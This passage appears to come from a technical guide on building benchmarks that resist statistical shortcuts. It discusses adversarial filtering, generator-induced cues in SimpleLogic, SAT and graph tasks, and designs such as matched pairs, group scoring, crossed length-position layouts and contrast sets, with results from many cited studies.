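The order of the other models also changed from one filter to another. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% (chance is about 33%). If 18 models' scores span ten points, adjacent scores differ by about 0.6 points on average. On a test of 1,000 items, luck typically moves a score of 40% by about 1.5 points. Much of the reordering may therefore be noise, as Phang and colleagues recognise, but that makes the ranking no more useful. On the two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models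 still tended to rank higher.

Newer results are less alarming. Ovcharov found that the more often a model agreed with Haiku's blind choices, the larger the gap tended to be between its blind scores on deleted and kept items. The correlation was 0.89 across 12 models, but only 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers hardly depend on the content of the options.

Those are blind scores, however, and a ranking uses scores on complete items. Weighting Ovcharov's results in the same way as before gives an estimate of how the filter changed them:

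| Model | Whole exam, estimated | Kept items | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 95.9% | 95.8% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.3% | 74.0% | −5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 64.9% | 57.5% | −7.4 |
| Nova Pro | 63.1% | 58.0% | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.0% | 54.0% | −8.0 |

Haiku drops from just above Nova Pro to just below it, but Llama 3.3 70B loses slightly more than Haiku even though it was not the filter. With samples of only 400 kept and 200 deleted items, these differences are too small to establish a penalty for being the filter.

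Audit-Prune doesn't use a language model to choose which items to delete, so there is no particular reason to expect it to disadvantage any one model. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on TruthfulQA-476 and on the full benchmark, and the rank correlation was 0.915. For 50 random subsets of the same size, the correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.961, and it fell below 0.915 in 8% of them. Cleaning may therefore have changed the ranking slightly more than random deletion would. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the original ranking may have favored models that followed the negations.

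Filtering can also raise the share of items with wrong or debatable keys, because such items are hard to predict and so tend to survive. Five people had labelled each of the SNLI and MultiNLI items that Phang and colleagues used, and the stronger the filter, the less these people agreed about the items it kept. If 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong key and a filter keeps 250 items, including all 20, the error rate rises from 2% to 8%. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filter models might reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but this would not solve the problem, because all 18 filters tended to keep disputed items. A designer who filters a benchmark should therefore recheck the keys of the surviving items, especially if a language model wrote them.

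## Can a program generate problems that carry no statistical clue?

A program can keep producing new items, while filtering can only select from existing ones. For logic problems, a program can also use words whose meaning is irrelevant and compute every correct answer exactly. This removes the clues that come from careless writing, but other clues follow from the logic of the problems and appear in almost any collection of them.

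### SimpleLogic and its two generators

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, demonstrated this with SimpleLogic, a family of small deduction problems. Each item consists of facts, rules and a query, as in this example:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tall.
- Rules: If kind, then calm. If calm and tall, then happy. If rich, then proud.
- Query: Is Alice happy?

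The key is "true". Alice is kind and therefore calm, and since she is also tall, she is happy. The proof has two steps, so the item has a depth of two. If the query were "Is Alice proud?", the key would be "false", because nothing shows that she is rich and SimpleLogic treats anything without a proof as false. The real items use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four rules per adjective, and have depths from zero to six.

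Choosing uniformly from all possible items would make a poor test because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators. The *rules-first* generator draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills in the facts and rules, picks a query and computes the correct answer.

The *labels-first* generator first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice. It sorts the adjectives into layers and states the true ones in the first layer as facts. Each adjective in a later layer gets a rule whose conditions are adjectives from the previous layer with the same label as it, so every true adjective has a proof. The generator then adds random rules, skipping any that would prove a false adjective. Both generators can produce the whole range of SimpleLogic items, but an item that one produces often can be rare from the other.

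### Why more rules make "true" more likely

A new rule can complete a proof but never undo one. If a generator adds rules without regard to the answer key, each additional rule can only raise the probability that the query has a proof.

Suppose the only adjectives are "kind", "calm" and "happy", Alice is kind, and the query is whether she is happy. There are six possible rules with a single condition, such as "if kind, then calm". The table shows the share of possible rule sets that prove she is happy.

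| Number of rules | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets that prove "happy" | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If a test had equal numbers of items for each rule count, a test-taker could score 85% just by counting the rules and answering "true" whenever there are three or more.

The same thing happens in the real data. The key is "true" for 49.9% of rules-first items with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues also found the tendency, at varying strength, in labels-first items and in items drawn uniformly. Its presence in the labels-first items is surprising, because that generator picks the labels before it writes any rules. Perhaps the link arose afterwards, when the researchers collected equal numbers of items at each depth.

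The number of rules is only the simplest such cue. More facts also make a proof more likely, for the same reason. Rules with many conditions make a proof less likely, because every condition must hold before the rule applies.

### What BERT learned from each generator

Zhang and colleagues used each generator to make 560,000 items, with equal numbers at every depth, and trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on each set. The table shows BERT's accuracy on new items.

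| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

BERT's accuracy at depth six fell from 95.5% on items from the generator that produced its training data to 57.3% on items from the other generator, although the rules of logic were the same. Someone who tested it only on items from the first generator would have concluded that it could reason.

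BERT scored 99.0% on the labels-first items at depth six after training on similar ones, so they were not too hard for it. The network was also large enough to carry out the deduction step by step. When the researchers set its weights by hand to do this, it solved every SimpleLogic item. Training instead led BERT to a different method that worked on items from one generator.

Training BERT on data from both generators did not solve the problem. The model scored 95.6% at depth six on the mixture, but 55.2% on items from a slightly altered labels-first generator that gives queries more alternative proofs.

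### Balancing the number of rules

A designer could remove the rule-count cue by deleting surplus "true" items at each number of rules, but this would leave the test with hardly any long items. Only 339 of the 2,322 items with 80 rules would remain, compared with nearly all of the 6,860 items with 38 rules.

Zhang and colleagues wanted half of the answers to be "true" at each number of rules, while keeping the original spread of rule counts and the original number of items. They therefore generated about ten times as many items as they needed and selected from those. This applies CLEVR's rejection sampling separately to each number of rules.

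The necessary amount of *oversampling* depends on how rare the rarer key is. If it makes up a share *r* of the items with some feature value, and the designer wants it to make up half without reducing their number, the generator has to produce at least

$$k = \frac{1}{2r}$$

times as many items. With 80 rules, 7.3% of the keys are "false", so *k* is about 6.8. The imbalance grows with the number of rules, and balancing up to 110 rules would have taken over 100 times as many items. Zhang's team stopped at 80, which covers 90% of the items.

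Here is what balancing changed at depth six:

| Trained on | Rules-first test | Balanced test | Labels-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rules-first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first model lost 7.2 points when the rule count no longer predicted the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the model's use of that cue. But the balanced items may also be somewhat harder, since the model trained on them lost 2.6 points too. In that case, the cue would account for roughly four or five points.

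Training on balanced items raised accuracy on the other generator from 57.3% to 68.1%, which suggests that the rule count had been interfering with learning to reason. Accuracy was still far below 99.0%, so other cues evidently remained after this one was removed.

### Balancing several features at once

Combinations of features predict the key better than single features do, so they require more oversampling. Zhang and colleagues give an example that adds one feature at a time:

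| Items with | Keys that are "true" | Minimum oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| also 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per statement, on average | 97.5% | 20 times |
| also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are minimums because they cover only one combination of values, and others may be more lopsided. The researchers conclude that removing several such cues at once is computationally infeasible.

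That conclusion is about training data. Oversampling by a factor of 55.6 for a training set of 560,000 items would mean generating about 31 million candidates. Zhang's team needed 20 hours on a 40-core machine to generate 5.6 million, so 31 million would take about 111 hours. A test of 1,000 items would need only 55,600 candidates, which the same machine could generate in about 12 minutes. Even if the worst combination required oversampling by a factor of 1,000, generating candidates for the test would take less than four hours.

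A small test may have too few items to include equal numbers of "true" and "false" items for every combination of feature values. For example, three features with ten possible values each have 1,000 combinations, so a test of 1,000 items has only about one item for each. The designer can instead select items in pairs, one "true" and one "false", that share the same three values.

Computing time would eventually limit how many features a designer could balance. In the example, each added feature multiplied the oversampling by about three. If that continued, balancing ten features in a 1,000-item test would require some 120 million candidates and 18 days of computing. But for a test of ordinary size, thinking of ten features worth balancing is the harder limit. Even the average number of adjectives per statement isn't an obvious one, and more computing time can't make up for a feature the designer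 forgets.

Some features cannot be balanced. If the query is not a fact and no rule has it as its conclusion, the answer is always "false". With 20 adjectives and 40 random rules, about 13% of the adjectives are not the conclusion of any rule. The designer can leave out queries about these adjectives, or accept noticing that no rule leads to them as a small piece of correct reasoning.

### Is there a right amount of balancing?

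Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. Balancing single features, as Gardner and colleagues ask, leaves cues in combinations such as "not bad", while balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. They illustrate the second problem with XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1:

| First digit | Second digit | Key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
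| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In XOR, neither digit alone predicts the answer, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs as well as the single digits, Schwartz and Stanovsky add four items that repeat the pairs with an extra mark in front and the opposite answer. Every pair then occurs once with each answer, and they conclude that no model could learn XOR from the resulting dataset.

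The mark and the two digits together still determine every key. Removing all information would require one more round of balancing, which would have to give the same complete item two different keys.

The second half of the argument is much less of a problem for a test, because a test does not have to teach anything. The four XOR items would make a good test because a model that computes the function scores 100%, while one that uses only one digit scores 50%. A designer can keep balancing smaller and smaller clues as long as the complete item still has one correct answer.

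The first half does apply to tests, although a test-taker needs somewhere to learn the remaining combinations. A thousand test items without answer keys offer little opportunity for that. If the generator is public, however, the test's small size gives no protection, because anyone can produce unlimited practice items with answer keys, much as Brown and colleagues did with VSI-Bench's templates.

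It also makes leftover cues harder to detect. If two features occur together in only 20 of 1,000 items, one key would need a share of about 72% among those 20 to reach a *z* of 2. A weaker pattern would probably look like luck. The designer can avoid this by auditing a million items from the generator instead of the thousand in the test, provided the audit includes any later selection.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also consider full balancing undesirable, because a model should know that elephants are usually taller than zebras. This is a serious objection for tests of common sense, but a weak one for SimpleLogic, where a preference for "true" in long items doesn't reflect any knowledge about the world.

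### Satisfiability: a cue that many models ignored

Newer tests of language models have similar built-in cues. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. An additional clause can only rule out solutions, so here more text makes "no" more likely. In large random problems, the answer changes from almost always "yes" to almost always "no" at about 4.26 clauses per variable.

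*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 language models on random problems with 75 variables, 320 at each of five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. The problems at 3.5 all had solutions, and those at 5.0 and 5.5 almost never did. Guessing from the number of clauses alone would therefore score at least about 80% over the whole set.

Most of the models answered "satisfiable" at nearly every ratio, so they did not use this cue. Their accuracy was high at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 upwards. The answers of GPT-5 (2025) shifted gradually towards "unsatisfiable" as the number of clauses increased. It may have estimated the answer from the length, or it may have solved some of the problems.

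Zhang, Chen and Chen made pairs of nearly identical problems, one with a solution and one without. With 25 variables, GPT-5 got both right in 79% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it was not relying on the number of clauses. Most other models were right on about half of the individual problems. With 50 variables, GPT-5 got both right in 35% of the pairs, but only about a fifth of its runs finished. In some pairs, the solvable problem has one clause fewer out of about 90, a small difference that a trained probe might be able to detect.

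Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, asked models to solve problems with up to ten variables or state that no solution exists. Near the critical ratio, the accuracy of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell to about 10%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better near that ratio than the others on easy problems. Hazra's team interpret the drop as a sign that the four models relied on statistical shortcuts, which stop working near the critical ratio. But conventional solvers also take longest there, so the problems themselves are harder too.

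The four weaker models also did better when a problem had many solutions, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. A random choice of values satisfies a single clause 7 times out of 8, so it satisfies ten clauses about 26% of the time. Asking for a solution prevents a model from scoring with a lucky "yes", but the model can still guess a solution when there are many, and it can still answer "none exists" whenever there are many clauses.

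### Graphs: the same task from a different generator

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and the typical question is whether a path connects two points. Points with many links are more likely to be connected to each other, so the number of links is a clue. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained small networks on random graphs with 20 points. The networks' accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs, but nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains or of two separate groups in which every point links to every other.

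Counting links fails on chains, where points have few links but are connected, and on separate groups, where points have many links but are not connected across groups. The result sounds more extreme than it is, because Ye and colleagues counted a graph as correct only if the network was right about all 190 pairs of points. But the networks were large enough in theory to handle these graphs. They show that the training data made the difference. Training on graphs with paths too long for the network to follow rewarded it for counting links, and when trained without them it learned the correct method.

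Large language models also do much worse when the generator changes, but the reason is less clear. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with NLGraph, an existing benchmark of random graphs. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% on the benchmark's hard questions and R1 scored 96%. These graphs have so many links that a solver needs to look ahead fewer than two steps on average.

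The researchers then wrote a generator that controls how far ahead a solver has to look, from 2 steps to 800. Every model they tested eventually scored about zero as that distance grew. The high NLGraph scores therefore did not measure long searches, but the drop doesn't show that the models had used a cue, because the new questions were much harder.

The way a problem is presented can matter a lot. When the graph was a single chain, the models failed on long chains if the links were listed in random order, but all of them were nearly perfect if the links were listed in path order. Path order lets a model read off the path without searching for it, although the order does not reveal the key by itself.

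### What newer generators control

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a logic generator that uses random strings as names and changes them for each problem, so no word can become associated with an answer. The generator makes a false candidate conclusion by corrupting one randomly chosen statement in a proof, and it shuffles both the statements and the candidates.

These steps remove cues from vocabulary and order, but corrupting a proof can create new ones. For instance, if the altered statement contained a name that appeared nowhere else, a model could detect the corruption by looking for names that occur only once. Designers who build false items by damaging true ones should count such cues in both the true and false items.

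*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) also checked for surface cues. Its problems are about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. One question is whether the process can ever get stuck. For most tasks, the generator sets the answer first and then adds structure that does not change it. It also renames all the parts at random, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. The researchers report that simple surface statistics do not reliably separate the two answers.

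On the hard problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8%, and several weaker models scored within two points of the 25% that Koussios and colleagues expect from guessing. The weaker models evidently did not find a strong cue without training. The 25% assumes that guessing scores zero on the half of the test where the answer is a whole number. Always giving the most common number could score higher, so the share of those questions with that answer would be a better baseline for that half.

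Asking for the reasoning as well as the answer gives further evidence. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a puzzle altered so that its answer changed from "no" to "yes". OpenAI's o1 answered "yes" but gave an invalid argument. A test that graded only the answer would have missed the error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a considerable gap between correct answers and sound reasoning, though the gap was smaller in the best and largest models.

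### Testing across generators

A second generator can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified. The designer writes two programs that produce the same kind of problem in different ways, trains a separate model on each program's problems, and tests both models on both sets. A model that has learned to solve the problems should do well on both.

If a model fails on items from the other generator, the designer still has to rule out that those items are harder. The designer can check this by testing a model trained on that generator on the same items, as was done with SimpleLogic. When training is impractical, the designer can at least compare items of the same depth and length from the two generators.

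A failure can also mean that the model's training data included too few problems of some kinds. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) compares small networks trained on three graph generators. A simple random generator rarely produces graphs that require a long search, and the network trained on it did badly on those graphs. Another generator made every search length equally common and was designed to make simple rules of thumb useless. The network trained on it did almost perfectly on graphs from all three generators. But when its training included only searches of up to 12 steps, it could handle searches of 13 and 14 steps but failed on longer ones.

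Success on two generators is weaker evidence of reasoning if both contain the same cue. In both SimpleLogic generators, problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true", so a model that counts rules could do fairly well on either. To test for a suspected cue, the designer can build a check set that reverses the cue's relationship to the answer. If 80% of the long items are "false" and 80% of the short ones are "true", a model that answers "true" to long items and "false" to short ones scores 20%, while correct reasoning still scores 100%. This set should not become the benchmark, because a model trained on it could learn the reversed rule and score 80%.

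## Which designs make a cue useless by construction?

A check set that reverses a cue still contains a rule to learn, because the cue still predicts the answer. A designer can remove that rule by making the cue appear equally often with each answer. The surest way is to build the test from *matched pairs*, which are two items with the same cue value but opposite correct answers.

COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, provides an example. One item says that a woman hummed to herself and asks which of two options was the cause. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, wrote a second item with the same options and the opposite answer:

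| What happened | "She was in a good mood" | "She was nervous" |
|---|---|---|
| The woman hummed to herself | correct | wrong |
| The woman trembled | wrong | correct |

Suppose two items present the same two options but have different correct answers. A test-taker who sees only the options can't tell the items apart, and choosing the same option for both gets exactly one right.

The general proof is just as short. Suppose a test-taker sees only the cue and gives the first answer with probability *q* whenever the cue has a certain value. The two items in a pair look identical to this test-taker, so *q* is the same for both. The first answer is correct for one item and the second answer for the other, so the expected score is

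$$\frac{q + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The source of *q* does not matter. Even a huge model trained on the whole test, including the answer keys, would score 50% from the cue alone, because one rule cannot give two answers to the same input. With *k* possible answers, a matched set needs *k* items, one for each answer, and the score from the cue alone is 1/*k*.

A matched pair makes an answer's wording useless as a cue, because the same sentence has to be right for one question and wrong for another. Offering one true and one false answer to every question is not enough. In the two-option TruthfulQA, the wording still gives away many of the answers.

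### Giving credit only for the whole pair

When two-option items come in pairs with opposite answers, a test-taker who ignores the question still gets half of the items right, which can look like partial ability. A *group score* gives credit only when every item in a matched set is correct. A fixed choice then scores zero, as it does on AgentAbstain's paired tasks, and choosing the first option with probability *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*) on average, or at most 25%. A model that understands 60% of the pairs and picks a fixed option in the rest gets 80% of the items right but has a group score of 60%.

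This works only if the options are in the same order in both items, which the designer can ensure by shuffling once per pair. If the designer shuffles each item separately, a model that always answers A will get both items right in a quarter of the pairs.

COPA needed the repair because RoBERTa scored 59.6% after training on the options alone. BERT scored 83.9% on the test items that this options-only model could reliably answer and 71.9% on the others. After Kavumba and colleagues added a mirrored partner for each of the 500 training items, BERT scored 74.7% and 74.4% on the two groups. When the training set included pairs but stayed the same size as the original, the scores were 76.8% and 72.8%, so the pairs account for most of the narrowing. But the 500 test items still have no partners, so the guarantee does not apply to these scores.

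### Mirrored arguments

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, where the word "not" hinted at the right answer, every item already contained the material for its own partner. The designers had written the wrong linking sentence so that, together with the reason, it would support the opposite claim. Niven and Kao could therefore make the wrong sentence correct by negating the claim. In one pair, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google:

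| Claim | Correct sentence |
|---|---|
| Google is not a harmful monopoly | Other search engines do not redirect to Google |
| Google is a harmful monopoly | All other search engines redirect to Google |

Both items offer the same two sentences, so always choosing the sentence with "not" is right once and wrong once. The same applies to every other word in the sentences, including words nobody has identified as a cue.

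BERT's best run had scored 77% on the original items. When BERT was trained on the original data and given the mirrored test, its best run scored 53% and the average was 50%. The design guarantees 50% for a model that sees only the two sentences, but here BERT also saw the claim and the reason, so it could have done better. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about arguments.

That may be too strong. Kavumba and colleagues point out that BERT handles negation poorly, and the two items in a pair often differ only by a negation in the claim. A model that followed the argument but overlooked the "not" would also give the same answer twice and score 50%.

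The mirrored test also has a weakness. When Niven and Kao trained on mirrored data, performance rose above chance again, which they attribute to patterns that combine the claim with the sentences. In the Google example, a model can get both items right without understanding monopolies by choosing the sentence with "not" when the claim has a "not", and the other sentence when it does not. The proof does not cover rules that use the claim, because the claim changes between the two items while the reason and the two sentences stay the same.

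### Two photographs for each question

Goyal and colleagues applied the same idea to questions about photographs in VQA v2, their corrected version of VQA. For each question, a worker looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question about the new photograph.

If this had worked for every yes-or-no question, a model without the photographs would have scored 50% on those questions. A network given only the questions scored 67.0%, and always answering "yes" scored 61.2%. The corresponding scores on the original VQA were 78.4% and 70.8%, so the pairs removed only part of the problem.

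One reason is that many questions have no partner. For 22% of them, the workers found no suitable photograph, for example because bananas are nearly always yellow. For about 9%, the most common answer was the same for both photographs. The scoring can also help a guesser. An answer gets full marks if at least four of the ten people gave it, so if six said "yes" and four said "no", both answers get full marks.

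*Balanced Pairs* is a stricter subset that includes only questions whose two photographs have different answers that each earn full marks. *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (2018) uses it as an additional test for this reason. A designer who claims that a blind score of 50% is guaranteed should also count only complete pairs.

Scoring whole pairs also shows how little some models used the photographs. One network trained on the original VQA scored 50.3% on the new version but answered both questions correctly in only 13.5% of pairs. It gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs. After training on the paired data, it got 17.7% of pairs right and repeated its answer in 49.4%.

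The pairs are easier to complete when the designer can change the picture. *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this with clip-art scenes, and nearly all of its yes-or-no questions had one scene for each answer.

### Crossing claims with evidence

In FEVER, a model must decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. The wording of many claims gives away the label. In the training data, for example, 83% of the uses of "did not" are in refuted claims, because people often made false claims by adding a negation to true ones. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that, when the only labels were supported and refuted, RoBERTa reached 79.1% accuracy from the claims alone and 92.2% with the evidence as well.

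Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, removed this advantage by writing a contrary claim and contrary evidence for each item, then combining old and new in every way:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | supported | refuted |
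| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | refuted | supported |

Each claim and each piece of evidence occurs once with each label, so a model that sees only the claim or only the evidence will score 50%. World knowledge does not raise the score on its own either, because a model that knows Roth is English and ignores the evidence will call the first claim supported both times and be wrong once.

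Three systems that had scored 81% to 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored only 56% to 59% on the new combinations. These scores exclude the original items, however, and the 50% guarantee holds only when all four combinations are scored. A model that uses only the claim and gets the original item right will get the original claim wrong with the new evidence, and will get the new claim right with one of the two pieces of evidence. It would therefore score 33% on the three new combinations.

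Leaving out the original items also makes the systems look worse. Schuster and colleagues had picked those items from the ones that NSMN, the leading system, classified correctly. NSMN scored 58.7% on the three new combinations, so it would score about 69% on all four. That is well below the 81.8% it scored on FEVER, but well above what a system could score from the claims alone.

### Two photographs and two questions

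*NaturalBench* (2024) uses a similar square for photographs. Each question has a different answer for each photograph, and each photograph has a different answer to each question:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | yes | no |
| **Question 2** | no | yes |

To make these sets, the designers looked for similar photographs whose captions had been mixed up by CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that match images to text. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and the designers kept a question only if two people agreed on the answer. The main English version has 7,600 items.

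The benchmark's group score counts a set only if all four answers are correct. A blind model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero. If it answers "yes" to the two questions with probabilities q₁ and q₂, its expected group score is

$$q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2) \le \frac{1}{16}$$

or about 6.3%. The designers also report how often a model gets both questions about one photograph right, which is a weaker safeguard. A blind model may notice that the two questions are opposites, answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and get both right for one of the two photographs. It would score 50% on this measure, while random guessing scores 25%.

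The designers tested the guarantee by training GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the photographs. It still scored at chance on the other half. On six earlier benchmarks, the same kind of training raised its score well above chance, sometimes to the level of a model that used the images.

| | Single items | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
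| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9% | 14.8% |

The o3 and Gemini scores, from 2025 models, are the newest that *NaturalBench* reports. Some of the weaker models may be at a disadvantage, because LLaVA-1.5 and several others use a version of CLIP to process images, and the designers chose photographs that CLIP had confused.

### Making pairs with a program

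A program that generates its own problems does not have to search for similar photographs. It can change a problem, solve it again and keep the two versions if their answers differ. Take the logic problem about Alice, who is kind and tall. The query in both versions is whether she is happy:

| Answer "true" | Answer "false" |
|---|---|
| If kind, then calm. | If rich, then calm. |
| If rich, then proud. | If kind, then proud. |
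| If calm and tall, then happy. | If calm and tall, then happy. |

In the second version, nothing shows that Alice is rich, so nothing shows that she is calm or happy. Both versions have two facts and three rules, so counting facts or rules cannot beat 50%.

Replacing "kind" with "rich" in the first rule alone would change the answer, but then "kind" would occur less often in the "false" version and "rich" more often. Swapping the conditions of two rules keeps each word's count the same. It also leaves the final rule unchanged, so a test-taker who reads only the query and the rule leading to it learns nothing about the answer. The program should also rename the adjectives at random in each pair, so a model cannot learn which combinations tend to go with "true".

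With pairs, the designer does not have to balance "true" and "false" separately at each number of rules, as Zhang's team did for SimpleLogic. But not every problem has a suitable partner. If there are many rules, there may be several ways to prove that Alice is happy, and a single swap will rarely block them all. Keeping only problems whose answer one swap can change would favour those with a single proof. The designer can allow several swaps, and should check how the selection has changed the mix of problems.

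The direction of the change also matters. If the program always starts with a "true" problem and breaks its proof, any trace of the change will mark the "false" version. It is safer to start with a "true" problem in half of the pairs and a "false" one in the other half. Any later filter should keep or delete whole pairs, unlike AFLite, which could delete one of WinoGrande's twins and keep the other.

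### Crossing length and position

Multiple-choice items have several cues, and balancing each one separately may not be enough. For example, a test could put the key at A when it is the longest option, at B when it is the second longest, at C when it is the third longest and at D when it is the shortest. Each case makes up a quarter of the test, and the distractors are in random order. The key then has every length rank and every position equally often, so neither cue works alone, but the two together still help identify the key.

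Together, they still give a lot away. A test-taker can look for options whose position matches their length rank. The key always matches, and on average so does one distractor. Guessing among the matching options scores

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = 62.5\%$$

where the three terms are for zero, one and three matching distractors. (Exactly two is impossible, because the third would then have to match as well.)

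A *crossed design* includes every combination of the correct option's length rank and position equally often. With four options there are 16 combinations, so a test of 800 items would have 50 of each. If the distractors are in random order, every arrangement of lengths is equally likely whichever option is correct, so no rule based on length and position can beat 25%. The designer can add a third cue, but each added cue multiplies the number of combinations. The wording of the options can still differ in other ways, which only a matched set that uses the same four options for four different questions would rule out.

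### Editing items that already exist

For an existing test, the designer can write partners by making small changes to the items. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to ten datasets. A *contrast set* is an original item plus one or more edited versions, most of which have a different correct answer. People who knew the datasets well wrote the edits, typically in one to three minutes each, so 1,000 edits took about 17 to 50 hours.

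The table gives the accuracy of a strong model of the time on each of three tests, and the share of contrast sets it got entirely right.

| Test | Original items | Edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 (is a statement about two images true?) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

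On IMDb, the model got 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones wrong, which adds up to 22.0%. It got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs, so it almost never got both wrong. In nearly every failed pair, it therefore gave both reviews the same verdict, as a model would if it relied on words that the edit left unchanged.

The researchers found the edited reviews about as easy as the originals. When they tested themselves on items that others in the team had edited, they scored 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. On Quoref, a reading test, their scores fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so some of the model's 15-point drop there may be because the edited items were harder.

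A contrast set isn't always balanced. In one NLVR2 example, the original statement is true and all four edited versions are false, so always answering "false" gets four of the five items right. This strategy earns no credit if every item in the set must be correct, but it scores 100% if accuracy is averaged over only the edited items.

### How often should an edit change the answer?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues work out when editing removes a cue. They start with the same biased writer as before, who rejects a share *r* of the "no" items that contain a certain word. Among the edited items with this word, let *e* be the share in which the edit added it and *s* the share in which the edit changed the key. If these are independent of each other and of the other words, the share of "yes" answers among the edited items with the word is

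$$\frac{1 - r\left(s - es + \frac{e}{2}\right)}{2 - r}$$

This equals one half only if the writer was unbiased (*r* = 0), the edit always added the word (*e* = 1), or the edit changed the key half the time (*s* = ½). The first case needs no repair and the second is impractical for ordinary text, so the paper recommends changing the key in about half of the edits, regardless of which words they change.

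The formula describes the edited items on their own, so it doesn't contradict the advice to give every item a partner with the opposite key. Suppose 60% of the original items with a word have the answer "yes", which corresponds to *r* = ⅓. If every edit keeps the word and changes the key, then *e* = 0 and *s* = 1, and the formula gives 40%, which reverses the cue. The original and edited items together have 50% "yes" answers, so a designer who wants matched pairs has to publish both halves.

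Gardner and colleagues warn that real edits do not meet their assumptions, and the results differed between the contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb. Calculated word by word, the median share of BoolQ edits that changed the key was 43%, and almost no word cues remained among the edited questions. Every IMDb edit changed the key, and the edited reviews had about as many word cues as the originals. Turning a negative review into a positive one often means replacing words such as "fails miserably" with praise. The cue then changes with the key, so counting positive words can get both reviews right.

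### When edited items look different

An edit can leave traces that bring back the old cue. Two of the new COPA items say that a shirt "did not have a hole anymore" and that a woman "did not tolerate her friend's difficult behavior anymore". *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) gives the second as an example. If such phrases are common in the new items and rare in the old ones, a model can use them to distinguish the two sets.

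Suppose a model can always tell the original items from the new ones by a recognisable phrase. On the original items, it picks the option that looks right, and if it does as well as RoBERTa did, it is correct 59.6% of the time. The new items have the same options with the answers reversed, so it picks the option that looks wrong and is again correct 59.6% of the time. The options alone still give only 50% accuracy, but the options plus the phrase give nearly 60%. One way to prevent this is to write both items in a pair from scratch, in the same way, instead of adding a new item to an old one.

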